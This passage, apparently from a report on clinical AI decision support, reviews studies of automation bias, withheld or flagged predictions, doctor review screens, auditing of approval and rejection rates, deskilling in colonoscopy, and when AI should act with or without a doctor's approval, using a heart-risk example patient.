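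A co-pilot's explanation should give Peter's doctor something to check in the same way. Given "95th percentile; each standard deviation multiplies the hazard by 1.5", she can recalculate the result and ask where the 1.5 came from. "Peter carries many variants linked to artery disease" is easier to read, but she can't use it to review the basis for the advice, which US law requires exempt software to let her do.

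### Withholding doubtful predictions

Software that can identify which of its predictions are likely to be wrong could hide them. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* describes a test of this idea with 259 clinicians who treat hospital patients for acute respiratory failure. The illness has three common causes, each with its own treatment, and a patient can have more than one of these causes. Each clinician treated three patients on paper without AI, then six with it.

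One group saw all of the AI's predictions, while the other saw the message "the model defers to you" in place of the wrong ones. Clinicians in the second group first had to confirm that they understood this message to mean the AI was offering no opinion either way. The table covers only the decisions for which the AI's prediction was wrong or withheld, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

| | No AI | Wrong prediction shown | Prediction withheld |
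|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% (47–75) | 50% (36–65) | 55% (40–69) |
| Needed treatments that clinicians missed | 31% (22–42) | 41% (31–53) | 42% (31–53) |
| Unneeded treatments that clinicians gave | 40% (18–67) | 55% (28–79) | 41% (19–68) |

Wrong predictions reduced clinicians' accuracy by 12 points, and withholding them recovered five of those points. The remaining seven-point gap could be due to chance. Withholding the predictions brought unneeded treatments back to about the level without AI, but clinicians still missed as many needed treatments as when they saw the wrong predictions, a statistically significant increase over the level without AI.

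The clinicians may have taken the lack of a prediction for one disease as a sign that the patient didn't have it, especially when the screen showed predictions for the others. They might also have been tired, because the cases without AI always came first, but tiredness wouldn't easily explain why only one kind of error persisted. Missed treatments rose by 13 points among clinicians who had never used decision-support software in practice and by 2 points among those who had. Experience with such software may help, though the clinicians who had used it were also older and more often doctors.

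The experiment gave withholding an unrealistic advantage, because the researchers used the correct diagnoses to decide what to hide. In practice the correct diagnosis isn't known yet, so software has to predict which advice is unreliable. Brown, Wrenn and colleagues (2026), in *Auditor models to suppress poor artificial intelligence predictions*, trained a second model to do this, using emergency department records from two US hospitals. When the main model outperformed clinicians, showing only its more reliable predictions led to better decisions than clinicians made alone. But the clinicians who received these predictions were simulated using fixed rules, which assumed that hiding a prediction had no effect on them. The experiment with real clinicians suggests that this assumption is wrong.

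A preventive co-pilot will sometimes have to withhold an estimate, for example because the laboratory couldn't read enough of Peter's variants. A doctor could easily mistake a blank space beside "genetic risk" for a sign of low risk. The screen should show the reason, state that his genetic risk could be high or low, and prompt the doctor to decide on the basis of the 4%. Nobody has shown that this wording would prevent the mistake, and the clinicians in the experiment made it even after confirming what the message meant.

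### Signalling doubt

Software can also show its advice with a warning. The team that tested 44 AI-trained doctors in Pakistan has since tested such warnings with 72, in a trial described in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. The doctors assessed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations, three of which contained planted errors. One group saw only the recommendations. The other also saw a reminder of how accurate ChatGPT had been on a benchmark and, for each case, an accuracy rating with a red, amber or green light. The researchers averaged the output of three language models from different families to produce the rating.

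Doctors who saw the warnings scored 7.6 percentage points higher (1.4 to 13.9). Planted errors lowered doctors' scores by 14 points in the team's earlier trial, so the warnings might recover about half of that, although the two trials used different versions of ChatGPT. The same doctors received both the reminder and the coloured lights, so the trial can't show which helped. The doctors may have thought harder about the risky cases, or they may just have followed the lights, which would leave them unprotected whenever the three models made the same mistake as ChatGPT.

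The lights would also be less informative in a clinic, where errors are rarer. Suppose a red light appears for 80% of wrong suggestions and 10% of right ones. If half of all suggestions are wrong, as in the trial, 89% of red lights are justified. If only 4% are wrong, 1,000 suggestions would produce 32 justified red lights and 96 false alarms. Only 25% of red lights would then be justified, and doctors would soon learn to ignore them. A buyer should ask the vendor how often suggestions with each colour were wrong in ordinary use.

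Agreement between language models would be weak evidence that Peter's polygenic score is accurate, because the models can't verify it any more than his doctor can. A second polygenic score would be a better check. If the first puts his risk at 7% and the second at 4%, the doctor should see both.

### One suggestion or several

In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) tested whether offering 228 US critical care doctors several options would stop them from following one wrong answer. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and doctors treat it partly with fluids and with drugs that raise blood pressure. The software found 100 similar moments in past patients' care and ranked treatments by how many of the patients who received each one had died in hospital.

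Each doctor chose treatments for four to six difficult cases and saw advice, in one of three forms, for all but one of them. Five experts who hadn't seen the advice had already rated every possible treatment, and a choice counted as optimal if it had the highest rating for that patient.

| What doctors saw | Optimal choices | Optimal choices if they had always followed the advice | Odds ratio compared with no advice |
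|---|---|---|---|
| No advice | 47.1% (42.1–53.1) | | |
| One recommended treatment | 56.3% | 31.8% (28.8–34.5) | 1.69 (1.10–2.58) |
| Two or three options to consider | 47.9% | 31.2% (27.8–34.0) | 1.08 (0.72–1.63) |
| One to three options to avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% (38.1–47.8) | 0.81 (0.54–1.22) |

A single recommendation led to better choices than a list of options to avoid (odds ratio 2.08, 1.39 to 3.12). None of the three forms of advice significantly outperformed no advice. When a single recommendation was compared with no advice, the interval was entirely above 1, but the result was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons (p = 0.077).

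The doctors did much better than the recommendations they received, partly by adapting them. For example, they might keep the suggested amount of fluid but change the drug treatment. When the advice was good, they chose a plan one step away from it in 21.3% of cases, compared with 48.7% without advice. When it was poor, they did so in 38.8% of cases, compared with 25.5% without advice, though that increase could be due to chance. With poor advice, plans one step away were far more likely to be optimal than plans further away. But the doctors over-relied on the software to some extent, because they showed no clear sign of adopting its exact recommendation less often when it was poor.

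Lists seem to have been harder to use. Some doctors found conflicting options with similar confidence levels frustrating, and 23 of those who saw options to avoid wanted to know what to do instead. Sivaraman and colleagues suggest showing the most direct advice first and letting doctors open the alternatives.

That would suit Peter's doctor too, with "discuss a statin" as the first suggestion. She also needs to be able to accept only part of the advice, because she might want to measure his blood pressure again before discussing a drug. The intensive care doctors could improve on poor advice because they understood the treatments well, but a doctor who knows little about polygenic scores may be less able to do so.

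### Approving a plan that software has drafted

In the experiments so far, doctors worked through the case themselves. Google has tested a system in which software handles most of a case before a doctor sees it. *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes g-AMIE, a "guardrailed" version of Google's diagnostic chatbot AMIE that interviews patients without giving them individual medical advice.

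The chatbot takes a general history, asks questions to distinguish between possible diagnoses, and then summarises the conversation so the patient can correct it. A separate program checks each reply and rewrites any that contains a diagnosis or recommendation for that patient. The system then drafts a clinical note and a message to the patient with a diagnosis and next steps.

A supervising doctor later reviews all this in what Google calls a clinician cockpit, which the team designed with ten doctors. The conversation is on the left of the screen, the note in the middle and the draft message on the right. The doctor can edit the note and the message, and must then either approve the message or request a follow-up consultation.

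Actors played patients in 60 invented scenarios, all by text. In each scenario, g-AMIE, a nurse practitioner or physician assistant, and a doctor with only a few years of independent practice each did a separate interview. Like g-AMIE, the human interviewers had to withhold advice and write a note and a message. Twenty doctors with more experience supervised without knowing who or what had done the interview, and independent doctors then rated the results.

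| | g-AMIE | Nurse practitioners and physician assistants | Less experienced doctors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interviews without individual medical advice | 90.0% | 91.7% | 71.7% |
| Leading diagnosis correct, as graded by an AI | 81.7% | 63.3% | 53.3% |
| Supervisor approved the message, with or without edits | 93.3% | 93.3% | 80.0% |
| Supervisor's edits improved the diagnoses | 6.7% | 16.7% | 20.0% |

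g-AMIE did well, but supervision added little. The supervisors' edits improved its diagnoses in 4 of the 60 scenarios and made them worse in 13. With so few scenarios, the true share that edits made worse could be anywhere from about 13% to 34%. Vedadi and colleagues note that the worsening may partly be regression to the mean, since a very good draft has more room to get worse than to get better. Raters considered the supervisor's final decision appropriate in only half of the g-AMIE scenarios. In another 43%, they thought the supervisor hadn't edited the message appropriately.

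The raters may sometimes have been wrong, and the ratings didn't capture the purpose of some edits, such as removing invented details. Interviews with the supervisors suggested that they reliably corrected such details. Even so, an approval rate of 93% is poor evidence that a doctor's review makes a plan better.

The simulation has other limits. The human interviewers weren't trained in a way of working that was new to them, so the table is a poor guide to how they would perform in a clinic. The supervisors couldn't contact the patient themselves, and the researchers didn't plant errors to see who would catch them. Supervising g-AMIE took about 40% less time than a full text consultation, but the consultation time came from an earlier study. Everyone who wrote the paper works for Alphabet, Google's parent company.

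The cockpit also shows the supervisor the software's diagnosis and plan before she records her own. In the Nature Medicine study, this order increased deference. Google could hide both until she has read the conversation and entered a provisional view, but this would reduce the time saved.

### A review screen for Peter

The design below applies these results to Peter, who has a clinical risk of 4% and a polygenic score at the 95th percentile. Nobody has tested the design as a whole, so a clinic should try it on invented patient cases, some with deliberate errors, before using it with real patients.

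**What the doctor records first.** The first screen shows Peter's measurements, with their dates and sources, but no risk estimate or suggestion. The doctor corrects any errors and records whether Peter has a family history of early heart disease, with "not asked" as one of the options. She then records whether she thinks his risk is low, borderline, intermediate or high, and what she would do. She can't calculate a risk of 4% in her head, but if she chooses "borderline" and the software then shows 12%, she has a reason to look for a mistake.

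The software then shows her own answer next to its main recommendation, "4%, borderline: discuss a statin. High polygenic score favours treatment." Smaller text gives the vendor's combined estimate of 7%, labelled as separate from the guideline. It also explains that the estimate falls to 5.6% with the weaker effect found for heart attack and stroke together, and that another polygenic score could give a different result. She can open the alternatives, such as waiting or a calcium scan. The software doesn't prepare a prescription at this stage.

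**Which inputs she can check.** The screen should make clear which numbers she can verify and which she has to take on trust.

| Item on the screen | How the doctor can check it |
|---|---|
| Age, smoking, diabetes, current drugs | Ask Peter |
| Blood pressure | Measure it again |
| Cholesterol and kidney function | Compare values, units and dates with the laboratory report |
| 4% clinical risk | Enter the same values in a separate PREVENT calculator |
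| 95th percentile | Confirm that the report is Peter's; she can't check the sum behind it |
| Effect size of 1.5 per standard deviation | Look up the study, its outcome and the ancestry of its participants |
| 7% combined risk | Recalculate it from the 4% and the multiplier of 1.8 |

The doctor can agree with the software's suggestion, agree with changes, reject it or postpone the decision, and each choice should take about the same number of clicks. All four require a short reason, because asking for one only when she disagrees would make agreeing easier. If she rejects the suggestion, she also marks whether she disagrees with an input, the risk estimate, the guideline's threshold or the guideline's fit with Peter's circumstances. Rejecting the suggestion must cancel any order or message the software has drafted. The software records her first answer, the advice as it appeared on the screen,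 the software version and her final decision.

Suppose her first answer was to give diet advice and check again in a year. After seeing the genetic result, she chooses "agree with changes" and writes "repeat blood pressure, then discuss statin". As in Kenya, a yes-or-no record would miss this partial agreement.

The doctor should give Peter numbers rather than a paragraph written by the software, because laypeople in the Nature Medicine study were easily persuaded by fluent explanations. She could say that about 4 in 100 people with his age, blood pressure and cholesterol have a heart attack or stroke within ten years. His genes may raise that to 6 or 7 in 100, though another genetic test might give a different result. If 100 people at that higher risk took a statin every day for ten years, one or two would avoid a heart attack or stroke, and about one would develop diabetes because of the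 drug. She should also tell him that software helped with the estimate and that he can say no.

His answer goes in its own field, so that nobody later counts his refusal as her rejection of the advice.

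## Auditing the review and deciding when a doctor must approve

A clinic that records the doctor's first answer, the software's advice and her final decision can check whether her review helps. The easiest figure to calculate is the approval rate, the share of suggestions she accepts, but on its own it is very weak evidence.

Suppose Dr Shah and Dr Lund each receive 1,000 suggestions, of which 100 are wrong, and each approves 900. Dr Shah rejects all 100 wrong ones. Dr Lund rejects 10 wrong ones and 90 right ones. Their approval rates are identical, but they differ in the share of wrong suggestions they reject (100% versus 10%) and the share of right suggestions they reject (0% versus 10%).

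| | Approval rate | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dr Shah | 90% | 900 of 900 (100%) | 100 of 100 (100%) |
| Dr Lund | 90% | 810 of 900 (90%) | 10 of 100 (10%) |

Dr Lund would have done about as well by rejecting every tenth suggestion without reading any. An ordinary approval log doesn't include which advice was right, so someone has to establish that before calculating the two rates.

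### Disagreements about ears and gullets

Yi, Chae and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, asked three professors and ten trainees in Seoul to diagnose 100 eardrum images, first without AI and then with it three months later. For the main diagnosis, participants chose between a perforated eardrum, fluid behind the eardrum, and neither. The AI was right on 95 images.

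In 499 of the 1,300 readings, the clinician's first diagnosis differed from the AI's. Clinicians switched to the AI's diagnosis in 79.2% of these cases. Their final diagnosis was correct in 95.9% of the cases where they switched and 31.7% of those where they did not.

These percentages help to work out the two audit rates but aren't the rates themselves. Of the 395 suggestions that clinicians accepted, 379 were right and 16 were wrong. They rejected another 104. In 33 of these cases their final diagnosis was correct, so the AI must have been wrong. In the other 71 their final diagnosis was incorrect, and the paper doesn't report whether the AI was right. There were three possible diagnoses, so the clinician and the AI could both have been wrong, but the study's other counts imply that this happened in only two to seven of the 71. When clinicians initially disagreed with the AI, they therefore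 accepted about 85% of its right advice and rejected about 70% of its wrong advice.

A full audit would need more than this. The 70% comes from five images that the AI got wrong, each seen by 13 people. No group read the images twice without AI, so some of the changes might have happened anyway. In 33 readings, the clinician's first diagnosis was right and the AI agreed with it, but the clinician switched to a wrong one. Yi and colleagues attribute this to ordinary inconsistency over three months. They had no data on patients' age or sex, and they didn't measure how much harm each error would have done.

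*Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence* (Roser, Meinikheim and colleagues, 2025) reports counts that allow the same calculation for 22 endoscopists. The endoscopists watched videos of Barrett's oesophagus, a change in the lining of the gullet that can lead to cancer, and judged each video with and without AI.

| | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice rejected |
|---|---|---|
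| Ear images, initial disagreements only | about 85% | about 70% |
| Gullet videos, initial disagreements only | 36% (86 of 240) | 71% (50 of 70) |
| Gullet videos, all decisions | 81% (715 of 880) | 36% (55 of 154) |

The same endoscopists seem too reluctant to accept advice in the second row and too willing in the third. When all decisions are included, a doctor who had already reached the right diagnosis is counted as accepting the AI's correct advice, and one who had already made the AI's mistake is counted as failing to reject it. The rates for disagreements show how doctors respond to advice, and the rates for all decisions show the final diagnoses patients receive. An audit should report both, which is possible only if doctors record their own diagnosis before they see the AI's.

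### How to audit live care

In a clinic, nobody knows in advance which suggestions are wrong. To estimate how many are, experts can judge a random sample of cases without seeing what the doctor decided. The sample should include accepted suggestions, rejected ones and patients for whom the software suggested nothing. Penda's review of red alerts, for instance, couldn't show what the tool had missed. Expert review is expensive when errors are rare. If 2% of suggestions are wrong, experts have to read 1,000 to find about 20 errors.

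A cheaper method is to plant test cases. The clinic adds invented patients to the doctor's queue, some with a deliberate error, and blocks any resulting order. It should tell doctors that test cases exist but not which ones they are. Suppose Peter's doctor catches 16 of 20 planted errors in a year, or 80%, with a 95% confidence interval of 56% to 94%. A colleague who catches 12 of 20 has an interval of 36% to 81%, so the clinic can't tell which of them is better. If all its doctors together catch 80 of 100, the interval narrows to roughly 71% to 87%, or a little wider if some doctors are consistently better than others. Planted cases are therefore a good way to judge the clinic's review process, but they don't reliably rank its doctors.

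Some planted errors should be omissions. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study in which ten British breast-screening readers examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. For cancers that the AI missed, their median sensitivity was 71% without the prompts and 39% with them. The study was small and its cases contained far more errors than normal, but the drop is large enough to justify testing for the same effect. For a heart-risk co-pilot, the clinic could invent a patient whose father had a heart attack at 50 and leave out the co-pilot's prompt about family history.

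Review times can show that a doctor approved advice without checking it properly. A doctor who approves a statin in three seconds can't have checked the patient's blood pressure, kidney function and current drugs. A long review time doesn't prove that she checked them, since the screen may stay open while she takes a phone call. How fast is too fast also depends on the task. The median reading in the ear study took three seconds, both with and without AI, and that may be enough for a single image.

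The clinic should also calculate its results by patient group. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an audit by Obermeyer and colleagues of an algorithm that chose patients for extra care. The algorithm used past spending as a proxy for illness, and it chose too few Black patients because the health system spent less on them than on equally ill white patients. In a simulation that replaced spending with a measure of illness, the Black share of those chosen rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. Doctors who reviewed only the chosen patients could have approved them all correctly without noticing that others had been missed. So the audit has to compare how often the software makes a suggestion for each group, as well as how often doctors accept it.

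A model can also get worse after installation because the patients, the laboratory's methods or the software change, which is called drift. Individual clinicians will struggle to detect drift or a model that was poor from the start. Hundreds of US hospitals used the Epic Sepsis Model before anyone had evaluated it independently. A later check of 38,455 hospital stays found that it caught a third of sepsis cases and that about 88% of its alerts were false. A clinic with a preventive co-pilot can track the share of patients in each risk category every month, and run the same few hundred invented patients through the software after each update. The invented records should contain the codes that real records contain, or the test would miss a fault like the one in QRISK2.

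Actual outcomes accumulate slowly. If 10,000 patients each have a ten-year risk of 4%, about 40 will have a heart attack or stroke in an average year. Because of chance, a count of 40 is compatible with a true yearly rate of 29 to 54. One year of data could therefore show that the software had mistakenly halved everyone's estimated risk, but not that its estimates were 25% too low. Statin treatment also makes the comparison harder to interpret.

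It can take years to learn whether AI advice prevents deaths. In colonoscopy, which prevents cancer by removing growths early, many trials have found that AI helps doctors detect more growths, but the review *Human-machine collaboration in colorectal cancer screening* reports that long-term studies of deaths from bowel cancer are still lacking. In the meantime, a clinic that audits statin advice can count things that happen sooner, such as repeated blood pressure readings, drops in LDL cholesterol and drug interactions.

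### Losing the skill to disagree

A doctor can reject wrong advice only if she can still judge the case herself. A 2025 study of four Polish endoscopy centres by Budzyń and colleagues raised doubts about whether doctors keep this ability after they start using AI. The centres had introduced AI that highlights possible growths during colonoscopy. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without the AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, fell from 28.4% (226 of 795) to 22.4% (145 of 648).

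The 19 endoscopists were experienced, and the fall persisted after adjustment for differences between patients. But the study had no control group, and something else may have changed over those six months. If doctors tended to use AI for certain kinds of patient, the patients examined without it would also have differed. *Artificial Intelligence in FIT‐Positive Colonoscopy*, a 2026 commentary, advises caution for now.

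The main reply is a Norwegian study, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026). It followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 procedures before they had AI, while they used it and after the researchers took it away. The table gives the share of procedures in which they found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
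|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced endoscopists | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced endoscopists | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group changed significantly between the first phase and the last. But for the experienced endoscopists, the confidence interval includes a fall to about 23%, so a moderate loss remains possible. The less experienced endoscopists gained skill with time anyway, which could hide a loss. Pedersen and colleagues cite a study by Okumura and colleagues in which detection without AI did not decline over three years, but note that it has the same weakness.

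The two studies also measured different things. The Polish doctors were still using AI in some of their procedures, while the Norwegians had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that doctors may become less watchful when they are used to AI help and recover once it is gone. That recovery would make little difference to a clinic that never stops using AI.

Nobody has run such a study on heart-risk advice. A clinic whose doctors answer first can monitor the danger with little extra work by tracking those answers. If the doctors record "not asked" for family history in 10% of patients in the first year and 30% in the third, they have probably begun to leave the question to the software.

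### When AI alone does better

One reason to drop some approvals is that adding a doctor to an AI sometimes makes the results worse. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a trial by Goh and colleagues in which 50 doctors worked through six written cases. Doctors with access to GPT-4 had a median score of 76%, compared with 74% for those without it and 92% for GPT-4 alone. The ear and gullet studies show the same pattern.

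More recent studies have found a wider gap between AI and unaided doctors. In a study published in Science in April 2026, researchers gave the written records of real emergency patients to a preview version of OpenAI's o1, which newer models have since surpassed, according to Smithsonian magazine. Semafor's *AI outperforms doctors in ER diagnoses* (2026) reports that the model reached a correct or nearly correct diagnosis in 67% of cases, compared with 55% for doctors. Gustavo Carneiro, an AI professor quoted in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study evaluating performance of a large language model*, points out that the task was to give a second opinion rather than to make decisions in real time or manage patients.

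In October, Microsoft published results for MAI-DxO, a system that works through a case step by step. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) describes the test, which uses 304 difficult cases from the New England Journal of Medicine. The AI or doctor starts with a few sentences about the patient, then asks questions and orders tests. A language model with access to the full case reveals only what they ask for, and makes up a plausible result if the case doesn't include one. Another model grades the final diagnosis. In MAI-DxO, a single language model plays five roles, including one that ranks the possible diagnoses, one that challenges the leading diagnosis and one that objects to wasteful tests.

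MAI-DxO correctly diagnosed 83% of complex benchmark cases, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026). Doctors correctly diagnosed 22%, or 36% with access to textbooks and online references. On a separate set of more typical emergency cases, MAI-DxO scored 80% and doctors scored 47%.

| Task | AI alone | Doctors with AI | Doctors without AI |
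|---|---|---|---|
| Six written cases | 92% | 76% | 74% |
| Ear images | 95% | 87% to 94% | 54% to 79% |
| Gullet videos | 85% | 74% | 69% |
| Emergency records | 67% | not compared | 55% |
| Difficult published cases | 83% | not compared | 22% or 36% |
| Typical emergency cases | 80% | not compared | 47% |

The Microsoft results are strong evidence that AI can outperform a generalist on hard diagnoses, but they don't show that a doctor's approval makes the AI worse, because no doctor reviewed its answers. In the first three rows, doctors using AI were less accurate than the AI alone. Roser and colleagues note that endoscopists who trusted their AI blindly would have judged about 16% more of the videos correctly. That figure leaves out the videos on which the doctors were right to ignore the AI. The net gain would have been about 11 percentage points, which is still considerable.

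Little of this applies to Peter. Every patient in Microsoft's difficult cases is ill, so the test can't show how often the system would find disease in a healthy person, a main risk in prevention. A diagnosis can also be checked against a known answer, but whether "discuss a statin" is good advice depends on what Peter wants. KSL's *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose 'sequentially' like a doctor* reports that Microsoft will next test whether the system can triage patients in emergency waiting rooms, which is no closer to Peter's situation.

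*Augmentation or erosion?* describes two screening studies that are more relevant. MASAI, a Swedish trial of nearly 106,000 women, compared AI-supported mammogram reading with the usual reading by two radiologists. AI support cut the reading workload by 44% and raised sensitivity from 73.8% to 80.5%, while specificity stayed at 98.5%. Radiologists still made the final decision, so the trial supports reducing human review but not removing it. In the other study, AI checked 900 people with diabetes for eye damage without a specialist reading the images. Its sensitivity was 87.2% and its specificity 90.7%, which met the targets agreed with the FDA. Both studies tested the detection of existing disease, and none of these comparisons tested a decision about a preventive drug.

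The other argument for fewer approvals is that they take time and limit access. At two minutes each, approving 10,000 suggestions takes 333 hours, or about two months of a doctor's work. Where there are few doctors, the alternative to software may be no review at all. Yi and colleagues cite a survey in which 64% of African countries had fewer than one ear, nose and throat specialist per million people. This argument is stronger for a reminder to measure Peter's blood pressure than for his statin, since he has a doctor and needs to discuss the statin with them anyway.

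### What the doctor adds

Defenders of mandatory approval reply that doctors have information the software lacks. *The crucial medical question that AI can't ever answer*, a commentary by Weinstein and another doctor (2026), describes a retired teacher whose symptom checker favoured an invasive procedure for an abnormal heart rhythm. The patient cared most about a short recovery and being well enough to visit grandchildren, so medication and monitoring were a better fit. Weinstein works for Microsoft, so he has no obvious reason to play down what AI can do.

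For preventive drugs, this is the best argument for involving a doctor, because the benefits and harms are often close. But software could also ask Peter what matters most to him, and a doctor who approves the prescription in three seconds hasn't asked. The argument therefore supports a conversation with Peter, and a doctor's signature is useful only if it ensures that the conversation happens. The argument that doctors know things the software can't see has a similar limit. A doctor who has met Peter may know that he forgets his pills, but one who reads only his record has roughly the same information as the software.

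Approval also makes somebody answerable for the decision, but that helps patients only where the doctor can check the advice.

A single software fault affects every patient it applies to, while the mistakes of 100 doctors differ and partly cancel out. This is a good reason to distrust unsupervised software, but reviewing cases one at a time is a weak remedy, as the seven years of faulty QRISK2 scores showed. Doctors may also fail on the same cases as the AI. Working without AI, the endoscopists misjudged 27% of the videos that the AI got right and 55% of those it got wrong. The ear study found no such overlap, but it included only five AI errors and could easily have missed an overlap. Monthly checks across all patients are more likely to find a shared fault than requiring an extra approval for each case.

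### Three levels of approval

Whether approval helps depends on how often the software is wrong, how harmful each kind of mistake is, and the doctors' two audit rates, which are how often they accept right advice and how often they reject wrong advice. Suppose 2% of 10,000 suggestions are wrong, and doctors accept 98% of right advice and reject 60% of wrong advice. Their review stops 120 of the 200 wrong suggestions and blocks 196 of the 9,800 right ones. It does more good than harm only if following wrong advice is, on average, more than about 1.6 times as harmful as missing right advice. If the software improves so that only 0.5% of its suggestions are wrong, the review stops 30 wrong suggestions and blocks 199 right ones, so following wrong advice would have to be more than about 6.6 times as harmful.

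The ratio may well be that high for a drug that could interact dangerously with another, but it is probably below one for a blood pressure reminder, because an unnecessary reading does almost no harm. The level of approval should therefore depend on the action rather than on the product.

| | What happens | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval of every case | A doctor decides on each suggestion before anything happens | Starting a statin | She may stop reading the suggestions |
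| Approval by exception | The software handles routine cases and refers the rest to a doctor | Ordering a repeat cholesterol test | She never sees the errors that the software doesn't recognise |
| Autonomy for a defined task | The software acts alone within fixed limits, and the clinic audits it | Reminding a patient to measure his blood pressure | A fault can reach many patients before an audit finds it |

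The law requires a doctor to approve some actions, such as starting Peter on a statin, regardless of the arithmetic. Utah's trial, however, is moving towards letting AI renew prescriptions without a doctor's approval.

Approval by exception depends on the rules for referring cases to doctors. A co-pilot that orders repeat cholesterol tests could refer anyone with a missing value, a result far from the last one or a new drug on the record. These rules catch only the problems someone anticipated, so the clinic should also send doctors a random sample of the cases the software handled alone. Suppose it handles 9,000 cases and doctors review 450. If they find no errors, the true error rate could still be as high as about 0.7%, or 60 patients. That error rate may be acceptable for ordering blood tests but not for prescribing drugs.

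A clinic should require full approval at first and relax it for one action at a time, once planted cases and expert samples show that the doctors' review adds little. It should decide beforehand what would bring full approval back. For repeat cholesterol tests, that might be five wrong orders in a sample of 450, or any software update that changes the advice for the invented patients.
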